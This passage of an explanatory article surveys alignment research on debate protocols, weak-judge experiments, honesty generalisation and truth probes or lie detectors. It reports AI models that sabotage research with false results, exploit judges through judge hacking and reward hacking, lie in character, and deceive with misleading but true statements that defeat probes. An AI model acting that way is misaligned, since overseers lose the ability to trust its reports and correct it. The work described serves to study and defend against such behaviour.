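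In the thousand-step example, the estimator can answer that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the whole claim being false. The dishonest prover now has to find a mistake in them, but it does not know where the error is either. If it bets that some step's probability is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when the step is false, so on average it wins

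$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

The opposite bet also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error so well that it can't find it itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any prover and needs only modestly more computation, provided the prover splits each claim into a small, fixed number of subclaims. The computation required includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The prover would therefore have to split a thousand-step argument over many rounds instead of presenting it as a single list.

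The new rules make life harder for an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator can reject a sound argument by doubting every part of it a little. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a *stability* assumption. Suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such $\varepsilon$ and however the changes are correlated,

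$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

When $\rho$ is small, small doubts about the parts of a claim cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable, 100 of those would have to be overturned to remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so $\rho$ is 4. An estimator that assigns zero probability to a favourable majority must therefore be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and a prover with accurate information about the studies can identify it.

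By the same definition, a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 1,000 if the prover presents it as one list. If we overturn one step at random, each step has only a 1/1,000 chance of changing, but the conclusion always fails. An estimator can therefore deny the conclusion with errors of only a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the chain over ten rounds brings $\rho$ down to 2 in each round, but the small doubts still accumulate. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument $d$ levels deep, which is 1/2,048 here. The estimator's error has to be smaller than that, and the work required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so the debate would take far more work than checking all 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that debate reduces the work only for much more stable arguments.

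An honest prover must also know the correct answer to every subclaim that comes up. If it lacks a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. This protects the overseer from being fooled, but some of what the model knows will stay latent. The theory is also still changing, and the July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by using a new definition of stability.

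### What has to hold besides the debate

A good protocol is only part of what a developer needs before relying on a system trained with debate. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute set out the remaining parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

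1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Doing well at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is deployed.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Protocols such as prover-estimator debate mainly support the second claim. The first needs some guarantee that training has explored enough strategies, since an agent that never tries the winning moves will not learn them. To support the third, the developers would keep training the agent while it is in use. This also addresses the worry behind the impossibility theorems that honesty in training may not carry over to new questions. The fourth restricts the agent to uses where no single answer could cause a disaster, because even an agent that is honest 99% of the time will sometimes give dishonest answers. Buhl and colleagues call their safety case a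 sketch because several of the claims depend on open research problems.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments withheld information from the judges. In a study that Bowman summarised, experienced human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued about a story that the judge could see only in short excerpts. Judges were right 84% of the time, significantly more often than under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. Researchers at Anthropic then used versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge, and judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did not count that rise as significant, and claimed that its own training method was the first to produce a significant increase.

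More recent experiments use judges that are less capable than the debaters, which is closer to a person supervising a stronger model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested pairs of models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model judged a 122-billion-parameter one. These judges were all above a certain level of ability, and judges below it did not get the same improvement from debate. The result is good news for debate if people are still above the corresponding level when the debaters are far more capable than today's.

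They measured success with macro-F1 because a persuasive consultant can make a judge approve almost everything, and plain accuracy may not reveal this. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed answers are right and the judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 80%. An F1 score for one kind of verdict combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of such cases the judge catches. Here it is 0.89 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.44, so a judge who never catches a mistake gets a low score.

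An oversight method also has to work when models' outputs are optimized for the judge's approval. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tests this without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in front of weaker judges. For each move, the researchers could generate several candidates and keep the one that did best with the judge. Choosing the best of ten gave accuracy gains of 20–40%. In some cases the selected outputs exploited the judge's weaknesses, which is known as judge hacking, but extra rounds of debate reduced it.

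The same experiments cast doubt on how much of the benefit comes from competition. Improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides, within the margin of error. In these tasks, the judge seems to have benefited more from having a critic at all than from having the critic improve.

Training puts more sustained pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another language model as the judge. When they rewarded a single model directly for the judge's approval, approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose briefly and then fell. When they trained with debate, both rose together. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for the central hope, because debate kept the judge's approval in line with accuracy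 in a setting where ordinary training did not.

Other training experiments are less encouraging. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports more accurate proposals but also judge hacking. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They found that the incentives could still go wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

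Researchers can score these experiments only because they know the right answers, usually from a test suite, a proof checker or a text. The tasks therefore tend to be ones where a patient person could check a disputed step. The experiments provide evidence about whether competition brings out knowledge that can be checked step by step, but very little about a model that has learned something no one can explain.

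### Oversight or generalisation

In 2021, Christiano and Jonathan Uesato discussed how much knowledge of that second kind an overseer would have to deal with, under Christiano's post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The post proposed an experiment on a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Researchers who pretend not to know French would train it to answer questions about French grammar and the meanings of words, which they could look up. They would then ask about something they had never graded, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it has this information, and bilingual speakers would check whether its answers reflect it.

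Christiano guessed that training on two kinds of question would not be enough for the model to answer a third honestly. He thought success was more likely if the researchers also rewarded answers that were plausible and consistent with one another. They can tell that a translation of a phrase does not answer a question about its tone, even if they cannot judge the tone. A model that passes these checks must either tell the truth or invent very convincing answers, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. He still put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

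Uesato replied by distinguishing two kinds of optimism. *Optimism about generalisation* is the hope that a model trained to be honest where people can check will also be honest where they cannot. *Optimism about scalable oversight* is the hope that few if any important questions are beyond checking, because AI systems can summarise the arguments, produce scientific insights that people can evaluate, and guide them through the subquestions. Uesato held the second view and was sceptical of the first. He thought the experiment had a more than 80% chance of a negative result, and that such a result would count against optimism about generalisation but not against optimism about scalable oversight.

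Christiano agreed with that reading and said he too usually had oversight in mind. But he thought oversight inadequate in some cases and wanted an approach that would keep working however capable models became. In the exchange under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he suggested combining the two. If a model's honesty generalises to simple factual questions about the present, overseers could use its answers as evidence in a debate about harder questions.

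They also disagreed about consistency checks. Christiano thought it plausible that strict enough checks would leave only a scattered set of policies, though perhaps a large one. The question would then be whether the honest one was the easiest to learn. Uesato expected a range of policies to survive, from complete honesty to coherent but often wrong answers, and warned that the checks could make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano was about as optimistic about people supervising questions about "neuralese", the activation vectors that neural networks might pass to one another, as he was about French. Uesato was even more pessimistic about neuralese, since people have no dictionary or sense of grammar for it.

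Their main disagreement can be described using a table in the post that sorts questions by whether people could answer them quickly, with careful thought, only through a very thorough analysis, or never. Uesato thought the last group was small or empty. If he is right, debate and assisted judging can in principle give an overseer every answer they need, though the overseer may have to do a lot of checking. If the group contains questions like the one about the diamond, the overseer needs some other reason to trust the answers to them.

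The size of that group depends on whether what a model knows can be broken into steps a person can check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish two ways of knowing something. One is to reason step by step from things already known, which debate is designed to verify. The other is to pick up patterns from a great deal of experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that one approach will turn messy and another will work, without having an argument that would convince a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they could support it with an argument a layperson can verify step by step.

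Knowledge that came from patterns may still have a checkable argument for it, but that argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's own computation is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. The overseer needs only a checkable fact that would change the verdict, not an explanation of every pattern. In the SmartVault, one debater might point to the moment when a screen slides in front of the camera, and the judge could check the machinery's log. But if the predictor foresees the theft only from a pattern in the transistors that nobody can explain, the debater who says the diamond is gone has no such fact to show the judge.

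## What would count as a belief inside a model

If the predictor predicts the theft but no debater can point to a fact that shows it, the overseer might still learn of it from a probe on the predictor's activations. But a probe that separates true statements from false ones in training may be detecting any of several things.

Suppose the thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera picture. A language model with all the vault's data is writing a story in which a night guard talks to a reporter. The guard thinks the director has locked the diamond in her safe, but he has orders to say it is out for cleaning. When the model reaches the words "The diamond is", it could finish the sentence in five ways.

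| What a probe might pick up | The matching end of the sentence |
|---|---|
| What is true | in a flat across town, where the thief has just left it |
| What the model takes to be true | in the thief's van |
| What people would say | on its pedestal |
| What the speaker in the text believes | in the director's safe |
| What the model is about to output | at the cleaner's |

Truth probes usually score a whole statement as true or false, so one statement can only sort the five readings into two groups. "The diamond is on its pedestal" is true according to people who trust the camera and false on the other four readings, so the overseer can't tell from a low score which of those four the probe follows. An ordinary test statement such as "Paris is in France" usually has the same truth value on all five.

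A probe's only input is the model's activations, but its output can still match the truth and differ from what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses whatever the uncle says and gets accurate predictions that depend entirely on him but contradict what he believes. A probe trained to match the truth could likewise get correct answers by reversing a model's mistakes.

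### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also showed how easily a probe can find something other than truth. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Using LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, they trained probes on every subject except one and tested them on the remaining one. The probes classified statements about scientific facts correctly 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer used.

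The two researchers then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The probes scored 37–41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes did respond to it, but not as a measure of truth should. A second set of probes, trained on the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, scored only 53–60% on the negated facts.

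CCS did no better in their tests. It requires only that a probe's scores for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and lie far apart. The probes met this condition well, but their accuracy was 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave statements without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and statements with it an average of at most 0.04, which satisfies the condition almost perfectly whether or not the statements are true.

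More training data with negations would remove this particular fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others to remain. Researchers can label a statement with confidence only if its truth is settled, and on settled statements "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Consistency doesn't single out truth either. Let $x$ be a statement and $P$ the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

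$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" gives scores that add up as neatly as a probe for "true".

### Four requirements

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a later paper by the same pair, proposes four requirements for what a probe would have to find. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

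The first, *accuracy*, requires a probe's readings to be mostly correct on statements the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe passes on plainly worded scientific facts, but the CCS probes fail. The test statements need agreed answers, so a reading on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't show whether a probe works.

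*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another, as beliefs should be. A representation passes if "Paris is in France, and Toronto is in Canada" gets about the same score when its halves are swapped, and if a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low score for "Paris is not in France". The probes that handled negation poorly fail this test. Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must still add up to 1.

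*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading a representation work across subjects. A representation would meet this requirement if the same direction in activation space separated true from false statements about both cities and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models don't meet it. Marks and Tegmark found cases where the direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, but a probe trained on statements about cities would not help with statements about vaults.

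Finally, the model has to use the representation to work out what to output. In an invented example, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence it was using the representation. The reversed stock forecasts fail this test, because the uncle trades on his own opinions.

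A representation of what people would say might pass all four tests. It would be accurate on settled facts and reasonably coherent and uniform, and a model trained to predict human writing would use it constantly. A more specific test of use could help distinguish it from a belief. If researchers altered the predictor's representation of where the diamond is, its forecast of the reading on a scale under the pedestal should change. If they altered its representation of what people think, the change should appear mainly in its forecasts about people, such as whether anyone calls the police. This test requires a model that makes both kinds of forecast.

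### Whether there are beliefs to find

Some researchers doubt that a language model has anything like beliefs. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts sequences. In his view, saying that it knows something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda.

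Levinstein and Herrmann answer that these arguments confuse what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people came to track the truth in some areas because it helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. This means models could have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that models may contain nothing that meets their four requirements, in which case they think talk of beliefs would be much less useful.

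In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems through *propositional attitudes*, which are stances such as belief, desire or supposition towards a proposition like "the diamond is gone". If beliefs require a mind, he would use a broader category of attitudes that doesn't. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and that description helps to explain what it does.

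Chalmers's framework also shows how much a truth probe leaves out. A model might represent "the diamond is gone" because it believes it, has that outcome as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument, and the overseer would want to respond differently in each case. Chalmers further distinguishes active judgments, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A probe on the activations can therefore miss a belief that the current input doesn't bring up. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. Standard probes are far from this because researchers have to train a separate one for each proposition they think to ask about.

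A model's lack of a mind matters less for oversight than the possibility that it has no single answer to a question. A thermostat has no mind either, but it has one temperature reading, which controls the heating. Chalmers points out that language models answer many questions consistently, but that their answers to others depend on the prompt. He suggests that in those cases they make different judgments at different times. An overseer who wants to know what the model believes would have to decide which judgment counts.

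### A model playing a character

A model will say that the Earth is flat when told to play a staunch flat-earther, even though it says the Earth is round when acting as an ordinary assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count the flat-earther's answer as a lie because the user receives the same false answer whether the model is deceiving or acting. They define lying by the model's *default belief*, the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They establish this belief by asking each question five times.

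The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, pairing the ordinary assistant's answers with those of 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A probe could score well on such data just by detecting the instruction that sets up the character, so they also placed the assistant's true answer after that instruction. True and false answers then followed the same text. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially on this version.

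To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built three groups of cases that set truth against something else. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer the more likely output. In the second, the prompt said that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and might or might not say so. The third set truth against following instructions. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" was correct but broke the instruction, while "[11]" followed it but was wrong. Every earlier probe failed on at least one group. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflicted with instructions, passed on all three.

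Some signal therefore survives role-play. But the researchers had discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, so in their data the truth, the assistant's default belief and what informed people would say are all the same. The result can't show which of the three the new probe follows. The ordinary assistant is also a character that training has taught the model to play. If training rewarded the model for agreeing with its evaluators, the assistant's default beliefs might be the human simulator's answers.

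A model's representation of truth can also shift without anyone assigning it a character. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and others (2026), who showed that representations of truth can drift very far over the course of a conversation. Suppose a probe with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5 first gives a statement an 82% chance of being true. If the same statement produces the activation (−0.2, 1.1) fifty messages later, the score is

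$$2 \times (-0.2) + (-1) \times 1.1 - 0.5 = -2$$

and the chance falls to 12%. The model may have changed its mind, or it may encode the same belief in a different way. Researchers could train a second probe on activations from late in conversations. If it recovers the original answer, the information is still there in another form, although the uncle's case is a reminder that this wouldn't prove that the model still believes it.

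Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be, partly because a model should be able to learn from what it reads in a conversation. An overseer who trains a probe on single statements and then uses it to monitor a long task needs an answer, because a low score late in the task could mean either that the model has learned something or that what the probe measures is too unstable to count as a belief.

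### A Go player

A program that has only played Go has no sentences to judge true or false. Burns points out that MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts that are not connected to language. Christiano says he is particularly interested in whether methods for finding beliefs without labels would work on Go programs, because those programs were not trained on a large collection of mostly true sentences.

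Probes have worked on Othello, a simpler board game. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and others trained a network to play Othello and then trained probes to read the pieces' positions from its activations. One probe detected whether there was a black tile on e4. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The network thus had an accurate representation of the board and used it, although it had never learned a language.

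People can label an Othello board perfectly, and they can label many Go positions, for instance by whether a group of stones will survive. But a strong Go program may rely on patterns that nobody has named, so researchers would have no labels to train a probe on. They also can't use pairs of opposite statements, as in the experiments on negation, because the program accepts only board positions. Chalmers would probably still say that the program has attitudes in his broader sense, since he includes a mouse's map-like representation of places. The difficulty is ontology mismatch, because the program has something that works like a belief but researchers can't express it as a question in English.

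In Go, researchers can check a probe's verdict on a position by playing the game out, or having a stronger program do so, and seeing who wins. They could then test the probe on positions that no human player could judge, which is the kind of case the overseer of the SmartVault cares about.

### Beliefs that researchers implant

Another way to test a belief reader is to give a model a belief and see whether the reader finds it. In an early attempt to implant a belief, which Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the implanted fact did fairly well on use and poorly on coherence.

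A newer method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains a model on invented articles and reports from a world where the new fact is true. The model might learn only to play a character who lives in that world. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the ability to adopt characters complicates attempts to edit beliefs, citing Slocum and others (2025).

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that the method can also disturb beliefs it was never meant to touch. They trained a finished chat model, Qwen3-14B, on documents about invented entities, and it came to give those entities a 95% chance of being real. It also gave Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%. They call this *reality drift*. Their remedy, *grafting*, trains on the documents at an earlier stage, before the model has learned to be an assistant, and adds the resulting change in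 weights to the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \Delta$$

The grafted model believed in the invented entities just as strongly, at 98%, while its figure for Harry Potter rose only to 25%.

Nutter and colleagues measured belief in two ways. They calculated the probability that the model would continue a prompt such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" with the word "real", and they used a linear truth probe trained on unrelated facts. Both measures showed less damage from grafting than from ordinary training, but they differed on the kind of damage. On the first measure, the model trained in the ordinary way had come to treat made-up things as real. On the probe, real things had mainly become less credible, with their average score falling from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

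Two measures of the same belief should agree about where that belief has changed. Their disagreement may arise because the first measure tracks what the model is about to output. Or a probe trained on other facts may be poorly suited to statements about what exists, since it gave made-up things a 45% chance of being real even in the unmodified model. Until we know which explanation is right, both measures are more useful for comparing training methods than for determining what a model believes.

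A harder test uses models that have learned to say the opposite of what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated lie detectors on 13 such models. Cooney first verified the models' hidden beliefs in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A detector that read the chain of thought did better, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

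### A signal that is safe to act on

Burns uses a less demanding standard. He doesn't commit to a precise account of honesty in a model, and asks whether it would be fine to act as though its answers were true. He did not claim that the models he studied had beliefs in a very meaningful sense, and he doubted that his approach required them to. Other researchers define lies by behaviour alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if a model told to deceive gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly.

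A behavioural definition works well where someone knows the right answer or can check it. A museum director who is warned that the diamond is gone can go and look, whatever the predictor believes. The hard case is a signal that nobody can check, where a good record on visible thefts isn't enough because a human simulator would have one too. Coherence, uniformity and use matter to an overseer because they provide some evidence about how a signal will behave on questions that have no labels, even if philosophers never agree on whether to call it a belief.

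Even reading a model's beliefs in the full sense would not be enough to catch every deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. After the diamond is stolen, for example, the statement "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" is true, and the model believes it. A perfect probe for belief would classify the statement as honest, and the overseer would learn of the theft only by asking about the diamond itself.

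## Finding beliefs without labels

A probe trained on people's labels may track what people would accept instead of what the model believes. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted a method that used no human labels. He thought debate and amplification had a reasonable chance of working, but that too much of the field depended on them. He regarded the success of human feedback on today's models as weak evidence about models that know more than people do. If a method can find the right answers to questions people can check without using their labels, the same procedure can be applied to questions too hard for them to check.

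Burns also avoided relying on the model's outputs, since a model trained on human writing largely predicts what people would say. He looked for truth in the activations instead, for three reasons. First, keeping track of truth helps a model predict text, because after several true statements it should expect the next one to be true. Second, networks often represent useful features simply, as directions in activation space. Third, truth obeys logical rules that he expected few other features to obey. He cautioned that current models might represent only something like "what a person would call true", so a method that succeeds today might be finding a different feature from the one that matters later.

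### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned these ideas into CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They start with a list of yes-no questions and make a contrast pair from each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which. They run both through the model and record the activations at the last word.

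The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no". *Normalisation* removes this difference by subtracting the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation is a single number. "Yes" adds 4 to it and "no" subtracts 4, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1.

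| Question | Right answer | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | "Yes", normalised | "No", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 5 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The averages are 4 and −4. After they are subtracted, the sign of an activation shows whether the statement is true, whereas before it showed only the last word.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability. Write $p(\text{yes})$ for the probability it gives to the version ending in "yes" and $p(\text{no})$ for the other. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

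$$\big(p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no})\big)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is

$$(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$$

The second term penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is consistent, so its first term is zero, but its loss is $0 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$. A probe that classifies both versions as false by giving each 0 brings the second term to zero, but its first term is 1. Only a probe that gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other has zero loss.

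To answer a question, CCS averages the probability it assigns to "yes" and one minus the probability it assigns to "no". If it assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the combined score for "yes" is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$.

Training can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gives 0.2 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the one that scored better on the test questions, which requires knowing the answers. They also described a way to choose between the assignments without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. This depends on the model handling "and" correctly, and Burns and colleagues said only that it should work in principle.

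### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, which included judging whether film reviews were positive, choosing the right ending for a story and answering questions about a passage. They mainly compared it with *zero-shot prompting*, which asks the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers also tested a calibrated version, in which they adjusted the threshold until each answer came up half the time.

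CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for calibrated prompting and 62.8% for prompting without calibration. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out the model T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The gain over calibrated prompting averaged four points but varied widely between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. It was also about half as sensitive as prompting to the wording of the prompt.

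The direction it found also worked on other tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, where the answers could be "yes" and "no" instead of "positive" and "negative". Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to find a useful direction.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like the separation between knowledge and speech that an overseer wants. Most of the other models were barely affected by the absurd answers, so they offered little test of whether CCS stays accurate when a model is misled. Burns and colleagues also found that correct answers in the same position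 had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may simply have been thrown off by a strange prompt rather than imitating falsehoods.

In UnifiedQA, CCS was robust when it read the part of the network that processes the question. When it read the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the outputs' accuracy had. Useful information was therefore present earlier in the computation but did not reach the output.

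All these figures measure agreement with the right answers, since nobody had an independent way to find out what the models believed.

### Burns's plan for a superhuman model

Burns described a plan in which a better version of CCS would help separate a model's beliefs from human opinion, though he never claimed that CCS itself could do this. The plan concerns "GPT-n", an imagined successor to GPT-3 that predicts text well enough to know things no person knows. It might, for example, write accurate news articles for future dates. He assumed that GPT-n does not actively try to hide its knowledge from probes by obscuring its representations.

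Burns had three worries about CCS. It was unreliable and sometimes did no better than chance, though he expected ordinary engineering to improve it. GPT-n might have superhuman knowledge without ever computing whether a given English sentence is true. And since GPT-n would still predict human text, it would presumably represent what a person would say, and CCS might find that instead of the model's own belief.

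Burns answered the second worry with a thought experiment in which a prompt lists very hard questions whose answers GPT-n knows and people don't, along with the right answers. A good predictor should continue with more right answers. To do that, it has to infer that the speaker is telling the truth about such questions, so it should represent whether each statement is true. Burns put the chance that something like this would hold at 75–80%, though most of that came from the possibility that researchers could make it hold by changing the prompt or the training.

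For the third worry he relied on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a few *truth-like* features, meaning features that obey the logic of truth.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. One of them will be what GPT-n itself takes to be true.
4. Researchers can tell which one it is without labels.

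Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing among eight takes three. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining at this stage. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, did not seem very different to him.

In the simplest case only two candidates are left, GPT-n's belief and its representation of human opinion. Burns would then ask a question no person can answer, such as whether a newly designed alloy melts below 900 °C. The human-opinion feature should stay near 50%, while the belief feature should be well above or below it. A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, as the SmartVault's operators would be when they saw the faked picture. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people have no opinion. They could then apply the feature they had identified to the vault.

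The test assumes that no third candidate is confident about alloys. Burns considered one, "what a misaligned AI would say", which might represent a fluent and knowledgeable liar. If researchers had both this feature and the honest one but didn't know which was which, they would still know which statements the two disagreed on, and those would be the lies. Burns gave a rough sketch of how to identify the liar. He conjectured that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so its representations should predict the disagreements better than the honest ones do.

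Another reader doubted that there would be only a few candidates. Suppose a network stores three unrelated facts on three separate axes, with 1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. Any direction that weights each axis by 1 or −1 gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. There are $2^3 = 8$ such directions, all equally consistent, and only one scores all three facts as true. With a hundred facts, there are more than $10^{30}$ directions. The reader thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real networks to store facts in groups that could combine in a great many ways, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject.

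He also suggested that an overseer could avoid having to pick the right feature by rejecting an action if *any* sufficiently prominent and consistent feature classed it as bad. The overseer would then reject some good actions that a person would wrongly disapprove of, but it would not miss the theft of the diamond as long as the model's own belief was among the features searched.

### Whether the truth is simpler

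Christiano liked the research but thought the central issue was how simply a model represents the truth, not whether a method uses labels. If one linear direction is enough, reading the truth from it is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the SmartVault report, and training with labels plus a preference for simplicity should find it too. Methods without labels face similar difficulties if recovering the truth takes a complicated translation. He said the core hypothesis is that reporting the truth is simpler than using all of one's knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the training loss.

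Christiano thought this was more likely than not, at least until some time after models surpass human ability. He was less persuaded by Burns's thought experiment, because GPT-n could represent the truth of a sentence in a form that is hard to decode. He didn't see why a model that understood things people do not would represent English claims about them especially simply. Burns guessed that Christiano's figure was about 60% and wondered how much they disagreed. They were also estimating the odds of slightly different claims, since Burns counted cases where researchers first have to modify the model.

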